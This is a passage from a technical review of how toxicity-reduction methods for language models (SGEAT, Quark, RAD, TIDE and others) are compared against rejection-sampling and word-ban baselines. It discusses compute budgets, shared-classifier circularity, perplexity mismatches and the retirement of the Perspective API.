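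SGEAT and Quark are similar to rejection sampling in that they retrain the main model on its own output. Wang, Ping and colleagues developed SGEAT (self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training) in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. The model generates 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens, and the Perspective API scores them. The model then trains on the least toxic half, so the rejection is in effect done in advance. In the best version, the documents continue openings taken from the model's least toxic earlier texts.

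*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) repeats a cycle of generating, scoring and training many times. GPT-2 Large continues prompts, and the continuations are scored with the Perspective API and sorted by score into five equal groups. The model then trains on all five groups, with a marker before each text to show its group and a penalty for straying far from the original model. In the next round and in later use, the model receives the marker of the least toxic group. Learning to write like the best fifth of its own texts resembles best-of-5 sampling, but each new round starts from a model that has already improved.

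### Both baselines on one model

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they ran a word ban, rejection sampling, SGEAT and DExperts on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model. They took the banned words from Shutterstock's list. For rejection sampling, they generated up to four texts and used the least toxic if none was acceptable. The table gives toxicity probability over 25 continuations, perplexity on human text, and average accuracy on nine language-understanding tasks.

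| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 59% | 90% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3 |
| Word ban | 56% | 86% | 47% | infinite | 54.3 |
| DAPT | 43% | 79% | 33% | 10.40 | 54.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 39% | 78% | 28% | 10.18 | 54.3 |
| SGEAT | 37% | 77% | 26% | 11.19 | 54.4 |
| DExperts | 18% | 47% | 11% | 19.87 | 46.2 |
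| SGEAT and rejection sampling | 21% | 58% | 11% | 11.19 | 54.4 |

Every method in the table easily beats the word ban, but SGEAT is only 2 points better than rejection sampling. SGEAT is faster, though, because it needs only one draw. But when Wang and colleagues trained the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, its toxicity probability rose to 61%, probably because those comments were still more toxic on average than SGEAT's filtered text.

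DExperts has the lowest toxicity of any single method. It takes three times the computation of plain generation, while rejection sampling takes up to four times. But it lowers the model's accuracy to slightly below the 46.7 of a plain model a tenth of the size. Combining SGEAT with rejection sampling brings toxicity within 3 points of DExperts and preserves accuracy, which makes it the most attractive option in the table.

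Rejection sampling, however, performed surprisingly poorly. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it lowered toxicity probability after toxic prompts only from 0.90 to 0.78, whereas in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, a cap of four draws lowered it from 0.87 to 0.31. The choice of classifier should have made the reduction larger for Wang and colleagues, because they selected drafts with the Perspective API, which also measured the results, while Welbl and colleagues selected drafts with a separate classifier.

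If the same classifier selects the draft and scores the output, the output can score 0.5 or more only if all four drafts do. If each of a prompt's drafts is toxic with probability *q*, independently of the others, this happens with probability *q*⁴. To produce the 78% figure for toxic prompts, an average of at least 47% of the plain model's continuations would have to be toxic. That minimum occurs when *q* is 0.55 for 86% of the prompts and zero for the rest. The 28% figure for non-toxic prompts would require at least 17%.

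Wang and colleagues explain that language models rarely continue toxic prompts harmlessly, which could account for the 47% rate. A rate of 17% after harmless prompts is harder to believe. The drafts may not have been independent, for instance because they shared a random seed, or the score may have covered the prompt as well as the continuation. Either problem would make rejection sampling look weaker than it is, so the baseline may be better than its near tie with SGEAT suggests.

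Wang and colleagues had people rate 5,700 continuations from 19 models. Across models, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the Perspective API's scores. But the 19 models included neither the word ban nor rejection sampling, so these ratings can't be used to compare a learned method with either baseline.

### Papers that left the baselines out

Several influential papers compare a new learned method only with other learned methods. The table shows which simple baselines each paper lists and which classifiers it used. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced HSPD, the last method in the table, in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026). They had a model rewrite hateful statements politely and then trained other models on the rewritten text.

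| Method | Word ban | Rejection sampling or best-of-*K* | Source of toxicity labels or scores used by the method | Evaluation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGEAT | yes | yes | Perspective API | Perspective API |
| Quark | no | no | Perspective API | Perspective API |
| RAD | no | no | human ratings | Perspective API |
| DetoxiGen | no | no | human ratings | Perspective API |
| HSPD | no | no | Detoxify | Detoxify |

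HSPD includes a best-of-*K* step. For each statement, the program samples several rewrites at different temperatures and keeps the one with the highest value of λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original. The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, an open classifier. After GPT2-XL was trained on the chosen rewrites, its toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Shao and colleagues list no baseline that applies the same selection directly to GPT2-XL's output, so it is unclear how much of that drop a developer could get without the training.

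For Quark, the missing baseline could change the conclusion. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Lu and colleagues report these toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.520 |
| DAPT | 0.360 |
| GeDi | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.128 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 0.044 |
| Quark | 0.035 |

Welbl and colleagues reached 0.05 on non-toxic prompts with four draws from an untrained model, while Wang and colleagues reached 0.28 with nominally the same procedure. Rejection sampling nearly matches Quark and does far better than DExperts if the first figure is typical, but it falls far behind both if the second is. Because the models differ, a reliable comparison would require running rejection sampling on GPT-2 Large, which would take an afternoon.

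Quark was not trained on prompts for short stories, but its toxicity probability on them was 0.018, compared with 0.610 for the unmodified model.

### When training pays off

A learned method's clearest advantage is its cost at run time. Retrained models such as SGEAT and Quark need one draw per output, and the program can show the text to a user as the model writes it, which isn't possible with rejection sampling. Methods that steer with an extra model are also cheap if that model is small next to the main one. Deng and Raffel calculated the cost of generation relative to plain sampling:

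| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| Any method that retrains the model | 1 | 1 |

Drawing four samples takes only slightly more compute than RAD on GPT-2 Large, but it would take almost four times as much on LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta with 65 billion parameters.

Retraining takes a lot of computation at the start, which a developer recovers only with enough use. In SGEAT, the model generates up to 100 million tokens and then trains on half of them three times, for a total of 150 million training tokens. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one, so the whole process equals generating about 550 million tokens. Rejection sampling with four draws adds at most 60 tokens to each 20-token output. By this rough estimate, SGEAT takes less computation overall after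 about 9 million outputs. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts has 2.5 million outputs, so rejection sampling takes less computation for a single experiment, but a busy chatbot would pass 9 million quickly.

Training helps most where rejection sampling is weakest, on prompts that rarely lead to a clean draft. If training raises the share of drafts that pass from 5% to 30%, the chance that at least one of four drafts passes rises from 19% to 76%. Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. Rejection sampling left 78% of toxic prompts with a toxic continuation when it drew from the plain model and 58% when it drew from the SGEAT model.

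The benefit of a fixed amount of training shrinks as models grow. SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 27 points in a model with 126 million parameters but by only 16 points in one with 530 billion, although both started at about the same level. Training on more documents helped somewhat. Making five passes over the data instead of three also helped, but accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

Steering methods change even texts that would have been harmless, which Einbinder and colleagues call unnecessary intervention. Any change can damage style or usefulness. Rejection sampling returns the first draft untouched if it passes. For a product in which 98% of drafts are harmless, avoiding unnecessary changes may matter more than the difference in toxicity.

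### Rules for a fair comparison

A learned method and a baseline should be compared at equal computation, counting tokens from the main model, passes through any extra model, and classifier calls. On GPT-2 Large, RAD uses 3.4 times the computation of a single draw, enough for three full draws, so it should be compared with best-of-3 or best-of-4. On LLaMA 65B, RAD uses less computation than two draws, so a paper can fairly argue that its method is more efficient than rejection sampling. The computation for rejection sampling should be based on the average number of draws. Wang and colleagues describe it as four times slower, but that is the maximum.

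The prompts, temperature and number of continuations also have to match. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested RAD and SASA on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. At temperature 0.1, with three continuations per prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.639 for the plain model, 0.046 for RAD and 0.621 for SASA, with both methods at their strongest settings. At temperature 1, with 25 continuations, it was 0.991 for the plain model, 0.226 for RAD and 0.443 for SASA. SASA therefore had almost no effect in the first test but cut the toxicity probability by more than half in the second.

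The classifier that measures the output should not be one that helped train the method or choose its texts. A classifier that selected the texts can't detect the toxic ones it let through, because it has already scored them as harmless. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity as widespread. Researchers used Perspective API scores to label training text for methods such as DExperts, then graded the resulting models with the same API, so a model that had learned the API's errors was not penalized for them.

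Quark's results show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a method has exploited the classifier whose scores it was trained on. Quark was a tenth as likely as DAPT to produce a toxic continuation for a prompt, according to the Perspective API, which also supplied Quark's training reward. Human judges who compared pairs of texts found Quark's less toxic in 12% of cases and DAPT's less toxic in 12%. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that people rated Quark less toxic than every alternative. The tie doesn't prove that Quark merely exploited the classifier. If the pairs were random continuations, only about 2% of DAPT's would have been toxic, too few for the comparison to show much.

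A practical approach is to use the same classifier for training or selection in every method, then evaluate them all with a second classifier and a sample of human ratings. If Quark trains on Perspective API scores, rejection sampling should also use those scores to select outputs. The second classifier should be trained on different data where possible. Detoxify is a common choice, but as Hartmann and colleagues point out, its makers trained it on comments released by Jigsaw, so it probably shares some of the Perspective API's mistakes.

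A method with an adjustable strength should be evaluated at several settings, with toxicity plotted against fluency. In Saglam and Kalogerias's test at temperature 0.1, raising RAD's β from 50 to 75 and then 100 lowered its toxicity probability from 0.120 to 0.066 and 0.046, but raised perplexity from 5.50 to 6.25 and 7.21. RAD could therefore look better or worse than another method depending on which setting is reported. Varying the penalty produces the curve for down-weighting, and varying the threshold or the number of draws produces the curve for rejection sampling. The methods' toxicity can then be compared at the same perplexity.

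Comparing perplexities also requires the same scoring model and the same calculation. When one Qwen model scored plain text from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, Qwen's text had the lower perplexity, 4.09 compared with 4.46. When a larger model from each family scored that family's text, Llama's was lower, 3.54 compared with 4.28.

A mismatch of this kind probably inflates Quark's advantage in fluency. Lu and colleagues report perplexities of 12.47 for Quark, 11.31 for plain GPT-2 Large and 32.41 for DExperts, the last copied from an earlier paper. Niu and colleagues copied the same DExperts figure and identical toxicity results for GPT-2 Large, but list the plain model's perplexity as 25.45. The two papers evidently calculated the plain model's perplexity differently, and Quark's figure seems to come from the calculation that gave the lower result. Relative to the matching plain-model figures,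 Quark raised perplexity by 10% and DExperts by 27%, so Quark is still ahead, but by much less than in the raw figures.

### TIDE and the missing best-of-*K* comparison

TIDE, the method that Saglam and Kalogerias introduced, breaks several of these rules at once, and its results look spectacular. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The visible prompt stays the same, but the model receives slightly different input. The program works in rounds:

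1. The model completes the prompt, and the Perspective API scores the completion.
2. The program makes *N* copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise to each, and has the model complete and the API score every copy.
3. From the changes in score, it estimates which direction in the space of embeddings raises toxicity, and takes a small step the opposite way.
4. It stops when the completion scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

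If *X* is the current set of embeddings, Φ the toxicity score of the completion, *U*ᵢ the noise in copy *i* and μ its scale, the estimated direction is:

*g* = (1/*N*) × Σ [ (Φ(*X* + μ*U*ᵢ) − Φ(*X*)) / μ ] × *U*ᵢ

Noise gets a positive weight if it raised the score and a negative weight if it lowered it. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 challenging prompts at temperature 0.1, with three continuations per prompt.

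| Method | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.639 | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.120 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 0.156 | 5.53 |

TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 is a poor measure of how harmless its texts are. TIDE searches until the Perspective API scores a text below 0.5, and the metric counts how often the same API gives a score above 0.5, so it mainly measures how often the search failed. RAD at its stronger setting does better than TIDE on expected maximum toxicity, which doesn't depend on that cut-off, though with higher perplexity.

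At equal perplexity on GPT-2 Large, TIDE has a lower toxicity score than RAD (0.156 versus 0.209). When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same texts with Detoxify, the gap nearly disappeared (0.114 versus 0.121). On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, the gap remained large under Detoxify (0.091 versus 0.237). TIDE therefore has a real advantage on some models, but much of its lead on GPT-2 Large comes from the shared classifier.

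TIDE trains nothing, so it isn't a learned method in the sense used here. It generates many completions, scores them with a classifier and stops when one passes, so best-of-*K* is the most natural baseline to compare it with. Saglam and Kalogerias compared it with RAD, SASA, DExperts, GeDi and two methods that steer a model's internal activations, but not with best-of-*K*, rejection sampling or a word ban.

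The budget for such a comparison can be calculated from the number of completions in each round. With *N* = 8, each round needs nine scored completions, so GPT-2 Large's average of 3.17 rounds took about 29. At temperature 1, the program averages over eight completions for each score to reduce noise. Each round then needs 72 completions, and 2.22 rounds need about 160.

At temperature 0.1, plain best-of-29 would probably do badly. Dividing the logits by 0.1 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power, so a token that was twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely. Most of the 29 drafts would be nearly identical, so if one were toxic, most of the others would be too.

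A sensible version of rejection sampling would keep the first draft if it passed and redraw at temperature 1 if it failed. Even on a prompt where 90% of drafts at temperature 1 are toxic, 28 redraws would all fail only 5% of the time. The redraws would be less fluent, though, because plain GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 7.66 at temperature 1. If 64% of outputs needed a redraw, the average perplexity would be about 6.4, higher than TIDE's 5.53. TIDE might therefore keep an advantage in fluency, unless redrawing at an intermediate temperature gave enough variety.

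At temperature 1, the best-of-160 baseline looks much stronger. TIDE brought toxicity probability to zero, but perplexity rose to 13.98. Best-of-160 would return the plain model's own text, so perplexity should stay much closer to that model's 7.66. On a prompt where 95% of drafts are toxic, all 160 would be toxic about once in 3,700 attempts, so the chance of any toxic output in 25 would be below 1%.

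This assumes that TIDE uses 160 completions for each output, but it is unclear from the paper whether TIDE repeats the search for all 25 outputs or runs it once per prompt. If it runs the search once, the equivalent budget is 185 drafts for 25 outputs. The 25 least toxic drafts would still all be clean, as measured by the Perspective API, on most prompts where more than about 14% of drafts are clean.

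A further test would show whether the gradient estimate is useful. TIDE already generates and scores completions from noisy copies of the prompt, so the program could return the first one that scores below 0.5. This might work, because eight random directions cover very little of the embedding space. A 12-token prompt in GPT-2 Large has 12 × 1,280 = 15,360 embedding values, so on a smooth function only about 2% of the length of each step would point along the true gradient. Saglam and Kalogerias remark that small values of *N* work surprisingly well. The variety of completions may explain most of that success.

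### Comparing results from different years

A comparison can also go wrong because the classifier has changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of the Perspective API. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. A paper that sorts the prompts by new scores will therefore have about half as many toxic prompts, which are presumably more extreme. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of language model tests.

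Niu and colleagues' paper shows how this can affect a published comparison. They report a toxicity probability of 0.115 for DetoxiGen and 0.128 for DExperts, but they took the DExperts figure from earlier work, along with the figure of 0.520 for plain GPT-2 Large. When they measured plain GPT-2 Large themselves on 1,000 other prompts, they got 0.400.

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is less than 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain a drop of 12 points. A difference between the two sets of prompts is also an unlikely explanation, because DetoxiGen scored 0.115 on both. The classifier had probably become more lenient, in which case DExperts would also score below 0.128 if it were scored again. Given that uncertainty, DetoxiGen's lead of 1.3 points is too small to be reliable. Deng and Raffel avoided this problem by rescoring every method at the same time, as did Saglam and Kalogerias.

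Nobody will be able to do this with the Perspective API after it closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access and higher usage limits only until February 2026, and it offers no help moving to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can use them to see how closely a replacement classifier agrees with Perspective, or which cut-off makes it flag the same share of texts. The scores don't cover text written by a new model, so anyone comparing that model with an older method will have to run the older method again or find its saved output.

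None of the available replacements is ideal. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep using the same version, but according to its documentation, it marks profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind that name could change without notice, as the Perspective API did. Llama Guard and Google's similar classifier, ShieldGemma, can take their definition of harmful text from a written prompt, so papers that use the same model with different prompts are measuring different things. A paper should state the exact model version, any prompt and the cut-off.

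Publishing the generated texts is the best way to protect the comparison, because later researchers can score them with whatever classifier they trust. With 10,000 prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, each method produces about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes of text.
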